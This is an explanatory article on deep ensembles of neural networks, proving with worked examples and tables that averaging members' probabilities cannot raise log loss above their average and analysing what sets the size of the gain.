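# Deep Ensembles and Log Loss: What Averaging Neural Networks Guarantees and What It Does Not

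## What a deep ensemble is and how its predictions are scored

A deep ensemble is a group of M neural networks, called its members, that share one architecture and one training set and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. The ensemble's prediction for an input is the average of its members' predictions. Engineers use deep ensembles mainly where a prediction needs a trustworthy estimate of its uncertainty, as in medical diagnosis. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes them as the de facto gold standard for this purpose, ahead of approximate Bayesian methods, which try to infer a whole distribution over a network's weights. An ensemble needs M times the computing, memory and storage of a single network.

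Neural network ensembles are older than deep learning. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, used cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data as a test) to tune classification networks, then showed that ensembles of similar networks reduce the error that remains after tuning. Log loss is a standard measure of how bad a probability forecast was. Part of the appeal of ensembles today is the mathematical guarantee that the averaged prediction's log loss is never higher than the members' average log loss.

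### Why two training runs end in different networks

A classifier sorts an input into one of K classes. Its last layer produces K raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to 1. With two classes, logits of 2.2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1, and equal logits become 0.5 and 0.5.

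Training begins from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. A single-layer model has a convex, bowl-shaped loss surface, so with a suitable learning rate every run reaches the same minimum. A deeper network has many separate solutions of about equal quality. Which one a run reaches depends on the random initial weights, the shuffling of the data, random crops and flips of training images, and even rounding errors in graphics-card libraries, which vary from run to run.

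Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured these sources one at a time. For each source, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying only that source. The networks were about 90% accurate, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points between runs. Yet two networks with different starting weights gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images. They made about the same number of mistakes, but on partly different images. Disagreement was 10.6% when only the shuffling varied and 10.5% when only the rounding varied.

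Summers and Dinneen then changed the last bit of one weight's 32-bit representation and left everything else identical. After three passes through the data, the altered network was 41.27% accurate and the original 30.85%. By the end of training their accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.12% and 90.0%, but over many such runs the one-bit change caused roughly as much variability as any other source.

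Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that the weight vectors of two independently started networks are essentially orthogonal. Different weights can compute the same function, so this alone is weak evidence that the networks behave differently. Their predictions are better evidence, because independently started networks reach similar accuracy but disagree on many inputs, whereas snapshots from a single run agree far more.

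Researchers disagree about which source of chance matters most. Fort and colleagues found that the random start contributes more than the shuffling, while Summers and Dinneen found hardly any difference between sources. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examined image generators, which are also trained with random noise mixed in at every step. Varying that noise alone reproduced 77% of the spread in image quality between runs, varying the random start alone 67%, and varying the data order alone 51%. These effects overlap, so the shares do not sum to 100. The paper also reports retraining a model 24 times with all three fixed and concludes that rounding did not drive the spread, which is in some tension with the one-bit result. The disagreement mostly doesn't matter for building an ensemble, since people usually vary the start and the order together. In language models, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025),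 in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that varying either one alone gives most of the benefit of ensembling, though they averaged logits, whereas the standard recipe averages probabilities.

A network's test score is therefore one draw from a distribution. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, measured such distributions using 18,600 training runs, with 100 random seeds for each of 186 experiments. Many of the distributions were not bell-shaped, and time series forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers did. An ensemble averages the predictions of M trained networks instead of relying on one.

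### The standard recipe

The usual way to build a deep ensemble comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They wanted good uncertainty estimates without the machinery of Bayesian networks, and their procedure asks for very little beyond ordinary training:

1. Take a proper scoring rule (defined below) as the training loss. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is log loss under another name, so most training code already complies.
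2. Give every member the entire training set.
3. Draw each member's initial weights at random, independently of the others.
4. Shuffle the data separately for each member and train the members without any contact between them, in parallel if the machines are available.
5. At prediction time, average the members' probabilities with equal weights:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_1(y \mid x) + p_2(y \mid x) + \cdots + p_M(y \mid x)}{M}$$

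The default is M = 5, and Gillis and Trappenberg still call five the common choice. The recipe's one optional step is adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples shifted slightly in a direction that raises the loss. It helped on only some datasets. For regression, where the target is a number, each member predicts a mean and a variance, and the recipe replaces the resulting mixture with a single Gaussian. This simplification changes what the guarantee covers.

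An example with two classes and two members is enough to follow most of the argument. If member A gives classes 1 and 2 probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and member B gives them (0.5, 0.5), their average is (0.7, 0.3).

### Log loss and Brier score

Once the true class y is known, the log loss of a prediction p is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that p gave to that class:

$$\ell_{\log}(p, y) = -\ln p_y$$

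Log loss is also called negative log-likelihood (NLL) and is measured in nats. It is 0 when a prediction assigns probability 1 to the true class, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A uniform guess over K classes scores ln K, which is 0.693 for two classes. The log loss on a test set is the mean over its examples.

The Brier score is older in this role. Glenn Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned to hedge, writing down whatever would do well under the scoring system whether or not they believed it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes the incentive:

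$$\ell_{\text{Brier}}(p, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - t_k)^2$$

Here t_k is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. The score ranges from 0, when all the probability is on the right class, to 2, when it is all on a wrong class. In Brier's example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who gave a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

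Published Brier scores are not always comparable. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide the sum by the number of classes, K, so their scores on a dataset with a thousand classes are a thousand times smaller than Brier's formula would give. For two classes, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) counts the error on only one class, which halves the score. The numbers below use Brier's original sum.

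Unlike log loss, the Brier score depends on how probability is divided among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class receives 0.6 and two other classes share the remaining 0.4. Log loss is 0.511 however they share it. The Brier score is 0.24 if they receive 0.2 each and 0.32 if one of them receives all 0.4.

### Proper scoring rules

Both measures are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster can do no better, on expectation, than to report the probabilities she actually believes. Let q be the distribution of the outcome as she believes it to be, and let L(p, q) be the expected loss when she reports p:

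$$L(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, \ell(p, k)$$

The rule is proper if L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q. Lower scores are better here, as in Waghmare and Ziegel. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so their inequality is reversed.

With two classes, the expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. If class 1 occurs with probability q and the forecast for it is p, the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q, and the function is convex, so this is the minimum. With more classes, the expected extra loss from reporting p instead of q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q_k ln(q_k/p_k). For the Brier score it is the squared distance,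 Σ (p_k − q_k)². Both are zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

If class 1 occurs 70% of the time for inputs like this one, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for member B's 0.5 and 0.765 for member A's 0.9. By contrast, a penalty of one minus the probability given to the true class rewards overconfidence. If p is the forecast probability of class 1, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest when p = 1. Gneiting and Raftery reject the corresponding reward, the linear score, as improper for the same reason, despite its intuitive appeal.

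Propriety also matters in training, because the expected loss under a strictly proper rule, taken over the whole population of inputs, is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that a network fitted to a finite sample can still be badly overconfident, which is partly why they took up ensembles.

### Convexity

What makes averaging safe is a different property. A function f is convex if, for any two points a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

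$$f(\lambda a + (1-\lambda) b) \le \lambda f(a) + (1-\lambda) f(b)$$

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. A smooth function of one variable is convex if its second derivative is never negative. The second derivative of −ln p is 1/p², which is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so log loss is convex in the probability p given to the true class. Its slope is −1/p, which is about −1.1 at p = 0.9 and −10 at p = 0.1, so the curve is much steeper at low probabilities. The Brier score is also convex because it is a sum of squares.

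A proper scoring rule does not always guarantee that the averaged forecast scores at least as well as its members do on average. That guarantee has to rest on the convexity of the particular loss. Gneiting and Raftery prove that proper rules derive from convex functions, but the convex function in their theorem is the expected score of an honest forecaster. The loss on a single outcome, as a function of the forecast, need not be convex. For example, their list of strictly proper rules includes the spherical score, p_y divided by the square root of Σ p_k², which becomes a loss when negated. Suppose there are two classes and two members give the true one probabilities of 0 and 0.2. Their losses are 0 and −0.243, with a mean of −0.121. The averaged forecast, 0.1, has a loss of −0.110, which is worse.

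### The two members, scored

With these definitions, members A and B and their average come out as follows.

| Prediction | Log loss if class 1 is true | Log loss if class 2 is true | Brier score if class 1 is true | Brier score if class 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A (0.9, 0.1) | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Member B (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the two members' scores | 0.399 | 1.498 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
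| Averaged prediction (0.7, 0.3) | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Whichever class is true, the averaged prediction scores better than the average of the members' scores, but never better than the better member. The better member is A if class 1 is true and B if class 2 is true, so nobody can tell which to pick before the label is known.

The same pair of predictions gives an improvement in log loss of 0.042 in one case and 0.294 in the other, so something other than the members' disagreement must also affect its size. A user might also care whether the averaged prediction picks the right class more often, whether its stated probabilities match the frequencies with which events occur, and whether the computing used for five networks would do more good in one larger network. Another question is why deep ensembles work without resampling the data. In classical theory, each member is trained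 on a different random sample, while deep ensembles train every member on the same data and rely on the random start and the shuffling to make the members differ. It is unclear why that should be enough, let alone better.

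## Why averaging probabilities cannot raise log loss above the members' average

Whichever class turned out to be true, the averaged prediction of members A and B had a lower log loss than the two members had on average. The same holds, with a possible tie, for any set of members and any label. Take one input x whose true class is y, and let p_m be the probability that member m gives to y. Then

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(-\ln p_m\right)$$

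The left side is the ensemble's log loss on this example, and the right side is the mean of the members' log losses. The right side minus the left is called the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, under which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating the uncertainty estimates of deep ensembles, gives the inequality in this form as one justification for using them. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) states it for both log loss and the Brier score.

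### The proof

With two members, school algebra is enough. Let a and b be the probabilities they give to the true class. A square is never negative, so (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

$$\frac{a+b}{2} \ge \sqrt{ab}$$

Minus the logarithm falls as its argument rises, so applying it to both sides turns the inequality around:

$$-\ln\frac{a+b}{2} \le -\ln\sqrt{ab} = \frac{-\ln a - \ln b}{2}$$

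For log loss, then, the claim reduces to the fact that an arithmetic mean is at least as large as a geometric mean. If class 1 is true, the arithmetic and geometric means of the probabilities that members A and B assign to it are 0.7 and 0.671. Their negative logarithms are 0.357 and 0.399, the values in the earlier table. If class 2 is true, the means are 0.3 and 0.224, and their negative logarithms are 1.204 and 1.498.

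For M members, a tangent line does the work. The logarithm curves downwards, so it never rises above its tangent at 1, which means that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Write p̄ for the mean of the p_m and set t = p_m/p̄:

$$\ln p_m - \ln \bar p \;\le\; \frac{p_m}{\bar p} - 1$$

Averaging both sides over the members gives 0 on the right, because the mean of p_m/p̄ is 1, so the mean of ln p_m is at most ln p̄. Multiplying by −1 gives the inequality. If a member gives the true class a probability of 0, its loss and the members' mean loss are both infinite, so the inequality still holds. The ensemble's loss stays finite as long as at least one member gives the true class a nonzero probability.

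The two sides are equal only when every p_m equals p̄, that is, when all members give the true class the same probability. The members may still disagree about the wrong classes. Suppose that in a three-class problem two members each give the true class 0.6 but put the remaining 0.4 on different wrong classes. Averaging them leaves the log loss unchanged but improves the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.24, as calculated earlier. Abe and colleagues and *JUCAL* both call log loss strictly convex, but it is strictly convex only in the true class's probability, not in the whole prediction.

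A test set of N examples has one such inequality for each example. Let L_m be member m's ordinary test loss, which is the mean of its log losses over the N examples, and let L_ens be the ensemble's. Adding up the inequalities and dividing by N gives

$$L_{\text{ens}} \;\le\; \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \cdots + L_M}{M}$$

The right side is the average of the M members' test losses. Since the inequality holds on every example, it also holds on any part of the test set, such as the patients with one rare disease, and under any weighting of the examples.

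### What the proof needs

The loss has to be convex. Averaging can do harm under the spherical score, which is proper but not convex, as an earlier example showed. With a concave loss the inequality is reversed, and *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) proves that ensembles then get worse on average with every added member. Mattei and Garreau know of no use of such a loss in statistics or machine learning.

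The guarantee also requires the loss to be convex in whatever is averaged. Log loss is convex in the predicted probabilities, which the standard recipe averages. It is also convex in the logits, so averaged logits obey their own inequality. It is not convex in a network's weights. In *When Networks Disagree*, Perrone and Cooper (1992) warned against expecting an improvement from simply averaging the weights of several networks, because the weights have many different local minima. They averaged the networks' outputs instead.

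Finally, the averaging weights must be non-negative and sum to one. If they are unequal, the right side becomes the members' mean loss under the same weights. With negative weights, the inequality can fail. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, weights of 2 and −1 produce a combined probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.303, while the members' losses combine to 1.281 under the same weights. Perrone and Cooper's generalised method uses weights that sum to one but may be negative. Its advantage comes from choosing the weights that minimise squared error, given an estimate of how the members' errors correlate, and they note that noise in that estimate can lead to bad weights.

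### What the proof does not need

The argument does not assume that the members are independent. Perrone and Cooper had a stronger result that does. If the members' errors are independent and average to zero, averaging N networks divides the mean squared error by N. They acknowledged that these assumptions break down in practice as N grows. Jensen's inequality holds however correlated the members are, but it does not give the size of the improvement, which may be zero.

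The inequality also holds when the members differ in architecture, as they do by design in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (Zaidi, Zela and colleagues, 2020). Mattei and Garreau point out that the members could even be fixed physical models or the opinions of doctors.

The guarantee also holds when the test data differ from the training data. The proof uses only one input, its label and the probabilities that the M members assign to that label, so it doesn't matter where the input came from or whether the label is correct. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), on deep ensembles that forecast El Niño, reports that the Jensen gap for log loss widened under covariate shift (a change in the inputs between training and use) as the members' predictions spread apart. This does not mean the ensemble is robust, because its loss and the members' average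 loss can both rise a lot under a shift, leaving the ensemble badly wrong even though it scores better than its members do on average.

### Which member the ensemble is sure to match

The right side of the inequality is the expected loss of a member picked at random. If an engineer trains five networks, averaging all five will therefore do at least as well as deploying one at random, on average over the random choice. Mattei and Garreau write this as a chain, in which the ensemble's loss is at most the members' mean loss, which is at most the worst member's loss.

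The bound also has a version that applies before any network is trained, which is the version that matters when deciding whether to train one network or five. If all the members come from the same training recipe, each has the same expected loss as a single network made by that recipe, so the ensemble's expected loss is at most that of one training run.

The ensemble is not guaranteed to match its best member. On a single example, it cannot have a lower log loss than the member that does best on that example, because an average of probabilities never exceeds the largest of them. Zaidi and colleagues state as a proposition that the ensemble's log loss lies between the members' mean loss and the loss of an "oracle", an imaginary ensemble that uses the true label to pick the best member for each example. The lower limit is specific to log loss. In the three-class case above, the averaged prediction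 had a better Brier score than either member.

There is nonetheless a limit on how far the ensemble can fall behind its best member. No probability is negative, so dropping all but one term from the average can only make it smaller:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ge \frac{p_m}{M} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\ln \bar p \le -\ln p_m + \ln M$$

On each example, the ensemble's log loss exceeds any given member's by at most ln M, where M is the number of members. The ensemble's average log loss over a whole test set therefore exceeds the best member's by at most ln M, which is 0.693 for two members and 1.609 for five. The ensemble reaches this limit on an example only when all the other members give the true class zero probability.

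The guarantee that an ensemble's loss exceeds its best member's by at most ln M is weak. With five members, the limit allows a gap of 1.609 nats, which is the entire loss of a uniform guess over five classes. Suppose that on a five-class problem one member gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and the other four have learned nothing and give it 0.2. The averaged probability is 0.34, so the ensemble's loss is 1.079, compared with 0.105 for the good member, 1.309 for the mean of the members' losses and 1.715 for the ln M limit. Using the good member alone would give a lower loss, if we knew which one it was. Members of a deep ensemble usually score much alike, so such cases should be rare, although the unusually bad runs that Coakley and Gundersen found among forecasting models suggest that they do occur.

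### How an ensemble can beat every member

Over more than one example, the ensemble can have a lower log loss than every member. In the table, C and D are two members, and the first two columns give the probability of the true label on each of two test examples.

| Prediction | Example 1 | Example 2 | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.204 |
| Member D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.204 |
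| Average of C and D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

On each example the ensemble has a loss of 0.693, which is higher than the better member's 0.105. But the better member is C on the first example and D on the second, and each has a loss of 2.303 on the other example, where it is confidently wrong.

The ensemble has a lower test loss than its best member exactly when the Jensen gap is larger than the difference between the members' mean loss and the best member's loss. A small gap is enough if five networks have nearly the same test loss, but even a large gap may not be enough if one network's loss is much lower than the others'.

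Mattei and Garreau use the same inequality to compare ensembles of different sizes. The average of M predictions is also the average of the M smaller ensembles that each leave out one member. By convexity, the full ensemble's loss is at most the mean loss of those smaller ensembles, so dropping a randomly chosen member cannot lower the loss on average. If the members are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their joint distribution, the expected loss never rises as M grows. Deep ensembles satisfy this condition. Having the same individual distribution is not enough. For example, if the third member is an exact copy of the first, adding it makes the ensemble worse on average, because it only gives the first network more weight.

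They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell melanomas from benign growths in skin images. They averaged its predictions over many passes, with random units switched off each time. Log loss fell steadily as the number of passes grew, both on images the ensemble ended up classifying correctly and on those it got wrong. The result is about averages over many possible ensembles, so adding one particular bad network to a good one can still raise the loss.

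### Competitors from outside the ensemble

Some apparent counterexamples compare the ensemble with a model that is not a member, which the inequality does not cover. In an example from Perrone and Cooper, the task was to estimate a bell curve of known width from a sample of N points. Each member was a bell curve centred on the mean of all the points but one, and the ensemble was the average of these N curves. The ensemble had a larger expected squared error than a single bell curve centred on the mean of all N points. Perrone and Cooper attributed this to errors that were neither independent nor zero on average. The ensemble was still at least as good as its own members on average, but the single curve used one more data point than any member did.

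Bagging, which trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, has the same difficulty. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) begins with a predictor averaged over many fresh training sets and shows that its squared error is never above the average for a predictor trained on one such set. In practice there is only one training set, and resampling it only approximates drawing fresh ones. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples. In Breiman's simulations of linear regression with 30 variables, bagging did worse than a single fit once the regression used enough of the variables to be stable. This is consistent with the inequality, because bagging still did at least as well as the resampled fits did on average, and the single fit used all the data. In a deep ensemble every member trains on the whole training set, so the average member is the network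 one would otherwise have deployed. The inequality does not settle whether the ensemble does better than a larger network.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument is older than neural networks. Manski (2010), in *When consensus choice dominates individualism*, notes that it had appeared in statistical decision theory by 1950, in work by Hodges and Lehmann. Under a convex loss, a statistician who picks one of several estimates at random can do better by using their mean. Mattei and Garreau suggest that Stone, in 1961, was perhaps the first to connect the usefulness of ensembles with convexity. Stone considered a group that agreed on the value of each outcome but not on the probabilities, and asked when a decision based on the group's averaged distribution would be at least as good as the worst member's decision. The answer depended on extra conditions, so it is related to the log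 loss result but is not an early statement of it.

The argument reached economic forecasting in 1992, when McNees applied it to "consensus" forecasts, which average the views of many economists. According to Manski, McNees set out the cases of absolute and squared error; Manski's account does not mention log loss. *The uses and abuses of 'consensus' forecasts* (1992) calls it "tautological" that the consensus beats most individuals, and reports that about a third of forecasters still beat it on any one economic variable. Each of them did relatively poorly on some other variable, much as members C and D each failed on one example.

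Perrone brought the argument to neural networks in general form. In *Pulling It All Together*, a summary of a workshop talk, Perrone reports that averaging can improve performance whenever the cost function is convex. The convex functions listed there include maximum likelihood and cross-entropy, which amount to log loss for a classifier. Breiman's better-known proof covers only squared error. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) calls such results classical and extends them to the training loss of diffusion models, which turn noise into images step by step.

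Manski derived the same mathematical result from a farming example. Suppose that farms with the same logarithmic production function must plant before they know the crop price, and each chooses how much to plant based on the price it expects. If they all planted the average amount instead, their mean profit would rise by the actual price times the difference between the log of the mean expected price and the mean of the logs. With probabilities in place of expected prices, that difference is the Jensen gap for log loss. The gain is never negative, regardless of the actual price or what the farmers expected. Manski also cites experiments by Larrick and Soll (2006) in which most students did not understand the principle.

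### Why the guarantee is almost free

Because the inequality follows from a property of the logarithm, it holds even for networks that have learned nothing. Suppose two badly trained networks on a ten-class problem give the true class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. Their losses are 4.605 and 6.908, with a mean of 5.756, and the averaged prediction has a loss of 5.203. The ensemble's loss is more than half a nat below its members' average but still far above the 2.303 of a uniform guess. Averaging five copies of one excellent network also satisfies the inequality, but the ensemble's loss equals the single network's, so the four extra copies don't reduce it.

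Convexity doesn't explain why a deep ensemble's members are good or why they differ enough to produce a useful Jensen gap, so an explanation of why deep ensembles work well has to cover both. The members' mean loss is also an unreliable guide to which of two ensembles is better. Zaidi and colleagues found this on a set of small photographs in 120 classes, where they compared a deep ensemble built from the best of 15,625 candidate architectures with ensembles that mixed architectures. The deep ensemble's members were clearly stronger on average, so the upper bound on its loss was lower, but the mixed ensembles had lower log loss because their Jensen gap was larger.

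## What sets the size of the gain

The Jensen gap for members A and B is 0.043 nats if class 1 is true and 0.294 if class 2 is true, although the two networks disagree by the same amount either way. (Subtracting the rounded losses in the earlier table gives 0.042 for the first.) *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) expresses the ensemble's loss as the members' mean loss minus the Jensen gap, and uses the gap as its measure of predictive diversity. An engineer can therefore improve an ensemble by lowering the members' mean loss or by increasing the Jensen gap, provided that the change doesn't worsen the other term by more.

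### The gap as an average of log ratios

Take one example and, as before, let p_m be the probability that member m gives to the true class and p̄ the mean of the p_m. Subtracting the ensemble's log loss from the members' mean log loss gives

$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(-\ln p_m) + \ln \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{\bar p}{p_m}$$

Each member contributes the logarithm of the averaged probability of the true class divided by its own. The contribution is positive if the member gave the true class a lower probability than the average, and negative if it gave a higher one. The gain is the mean of these contributions. If class 2 is true, A contributes ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.099 and B contributes ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.511, so the gain is 0.294. If class 1 is true, A contributes −0.251 and B contributes 0.336, so the gain is 0.043.

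Only probabilities at the true label enter the formula, so we can't compute the gap for an example until we know its label. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) makes the same point about text, where the reduction in loss from averaging several models' probabilities depends on which word fragment comes next. Without the label, we can still compute an expected gap. If the ensemble's probabilities are right, class 1 occurs 70% of the time, and the expected gap for A and B is 0.7 × 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.294 = 0.118.

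The formula contains only ratios. Two members that give the truth 0.9 and 0.5 have the same gap as two that give it 0.009 and 0.005, although the second pair's losses are far higher. For two members whose probabilities differ by a factor r, the gap works out as

$$G = \ln\frac{\sqrt r + 1/\sqrt r}{2}$$

The gain is 0.059 when one member gives the true outcome twice as much probability as the other does, 0.553 when it gives ten times as much, and 1.619 when it gives a hundred times as much.

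### The variance approximation

A simpler expression holds when the members are close together. Write each probability as p_m = p̄(1 + t_m), so that t_m is the member's relative deviation from the average. The gap is then the mean of −ln(1 + t_m). The logarithm has the series ln(1 + t) = t − t²/2 + t³/3 − …, and the first term drops out because the deviations average to zero. Keeping only the second term leaves

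$$G \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{t_m^2}{2} = \frac{V}{2\bar p^{\,2}}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

The gap is roughly the variance of the members' true-class probabilities divided by twice their squared mean. Members A and B are each 0.2 away from their average whichever class is true, so the variance is 0.04 in both cases. If class 1 is true, the approximation gives 0.04/(2 × 0.49) = 0.041, and the actual gap is 0.043. If class 2 is true, it gives 0.04/(2 × 0.09) = 0.222, and the actual gap is 0.294. The two estimates differ only because the divisor is less than a fifth as large when the average probability is 0.3 as when it is 0.7.

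The approximation was too low both times, as it always is for two members. Mazur, Kościelniak and Struski (2025) prove in *Tight Bounds on Jensen's Gap* that including the t³ term of the series gives a value that never exceeds the true gap. Two members deviate from their average by equal and opposite amounts, so the cubes cancel and the variance formula is itself that lower bound. They also quote an upper bound from earlier work: the mean probability times the mean of the reciprocals, minus 1. It follows from the tangent line used to prove the inequality, which gives ln(p̄/p_m) ≤ p̄/p_m − 1. For A and B the upper bound is 0.089 if class 1 is true and 0.8 if class 2 is, so it is loose where the gap is large.

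With more than two members, the cubes need not cancel, and the error can be positive or negative. Mazur and colleagues also give a case where the gap has an exact formula. If the logarithms of the values follow a normal distribution, the gap is half the variance of those logarithms. For an ensemble, that is half the variance of the members' log losses. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so their logarithms are never exactly normal, but the formula gives a second rule of thumb.

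| Members' probabilities for the true class | True gap | V/(2p̄²) | Half the variance of the log losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.324 |
| 0.9 four times, 0.1 once | 0.244 | 0.093 | 0.386 |
| 0.1 four times, 0.9 once | 0.516 | 0.757 | 0.386 |

The last two ensembles have the same variance, 0.1024. The variance formula gives less than half of the gain when one of the five members is badly wrong, and overstates it by nearly half when only one is right.

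Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity*, explain why such formulas break down. They start from squared error, where the gain equals the spread of the members around their average, and extend the result to any loss with a continuous second derivative. The extension adds an error term that grows with the variation in the loss's curvature over the range covered by the predictions and the true value. The curvature of log loss is 1/p², which is about 1.2 at p = 0.9 and 100 at p = 0.1. The approximation is good when every member is near the truth, because the curvature barely changes, but Audhkhasi and colleagues warn that the error is high when several members are far from it. The variance formula therefore helps explain why gaps differ, but it measures large gaps poorly, and the exact formula is just as easy to compute.

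### Where the large gains come from

In the exact formula, each member's term ln(p̄/p_m) is bounded below but not above. It is never less than −ln M, because no p_m can exceed M times the average. It grows without limit as p_m approaches 0, so a single member can produce a gap of any size if it is confident enough and wrong.

Suppose that four of five members give the true class 0.9, and the fifth gives it less and less:

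| Fifth member's probability | Members' mean loss | Ensemble's loss | Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.301 | 0.244 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.326 | 0.680 |
| 0.001 | 1.466 | 0.328 | 1.138 |

The gap rises almost fivefold because the members' mean loss climbs, while the ensemble's loss hardly changes. So a large gap can mean that the average member did very badly, rather than that the ensemble did very well. The gain is still real for someone who would otherwise have deployed one of these networks at random, because the ensemble removes the risk of picking the fifth one.

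When all the members are confident and correct, averaging gains almost nothing. Two members that give the true class 0.9 and 1 have a gap of 0.0014. Most of a good classifier's predictions are like this, so a few hard examples can supply most of the gain on a test set. If 990 examples out of 1,000 have a gap of 0.0014 and the other ten have a gap of 0.294, as A and B do, those ten contribute about two thirds of the total. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar concentration in language models, though they measured it with averaged logits. They sorted tokens (the word fragments that language models predict) by how uncertain a fixed reference model was about them. As models grew, disagreement shrank more slowly on the difficult tokens, which accounted for a growing share of the remaining disagreement.

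Members can also agree because separate training runs lead to the same function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this for networks trained on graphs, such as molecules or citation links. The ensembles lowered log loss only somewhat, and for classifiers the averaged distributions were nearly identical to those of the individual members. When every ratio p̄/p_m is close to 1, every logarithm in the formula is close to 0, so the gain is small however many members there are.

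### The Brier score's gap is exactly a variance

For the Brier score no approximation is necessary. Let p_{mk} be the probability that member m gives to class k, p̄_k its average over the members, and t_k the 1 or 0 that marks whether class k occurred. For a single class, the members' mean score minus the ensemble's score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_{mk}-t_k)^2 - (\bar p_k - t_k)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_{mk}^2 - \bar p_k^{\,2}$$

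When the squares are multiplied out, the t_k² terms cancel, and so do the cross terms, because p̄_k is defined as the members' average probability for class k. This leaves the variance of the members' probabilities for class k. Summing this variance over classes gives the Brier gap.

For members A and B, the variance is 0.04 for each class, or 0.08 in total. This equals the gap between the members' mean Brier score and the ensemble's in the earlier table, which is 0.26 − 0.18 = 0.08 if class 1 is true and 1.06 − 0.98 = 0.08 if class 2 is true. Because the gap doesn't depend on the true label, two members that disagree only about the wrong classes also produce one, which is why averaging improved the Brier score but not log loss in the earlier three-class example.

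The main text of Abe and colleagues' 2022 paper has the subtraction in this identity reversed, as the ensemble's score minus the members', which would make a variance negative. The appendix has the right sign, and so does the derivation in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, the study of El Niño forecasts.

The Brier gap needs no labels, so a forecaster can compute it before the outcome is known, and the El Niño study uses it to measure what the networks do not know. With K classes, the gap cannot exceed (K − 1)/K, which it reaches when each member is certain and the members split evenly among all the classes. The log loss gap has no upper limit. The study trained three ensembles on climate simulations that covered 100, 175 and 249 years and tested all three on the same early period. The variance among the members' predictions fell as the training record lengthened, so averaging helped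 most when the networks had the least data.

### Why one more member does not hurt on average

The gap of one particular ensemble depends on its members, but Mattei and Garreau prove that, for convex losses and exchangeable members, the expected loss never rises as the ensemble grows. Marshall and Proschan first showed this in 1965, in work unrelated to ensembles. Researchers working on generative models rediscovered it in 2016, and others then noticed that it applied to ensembles scored by log loss.

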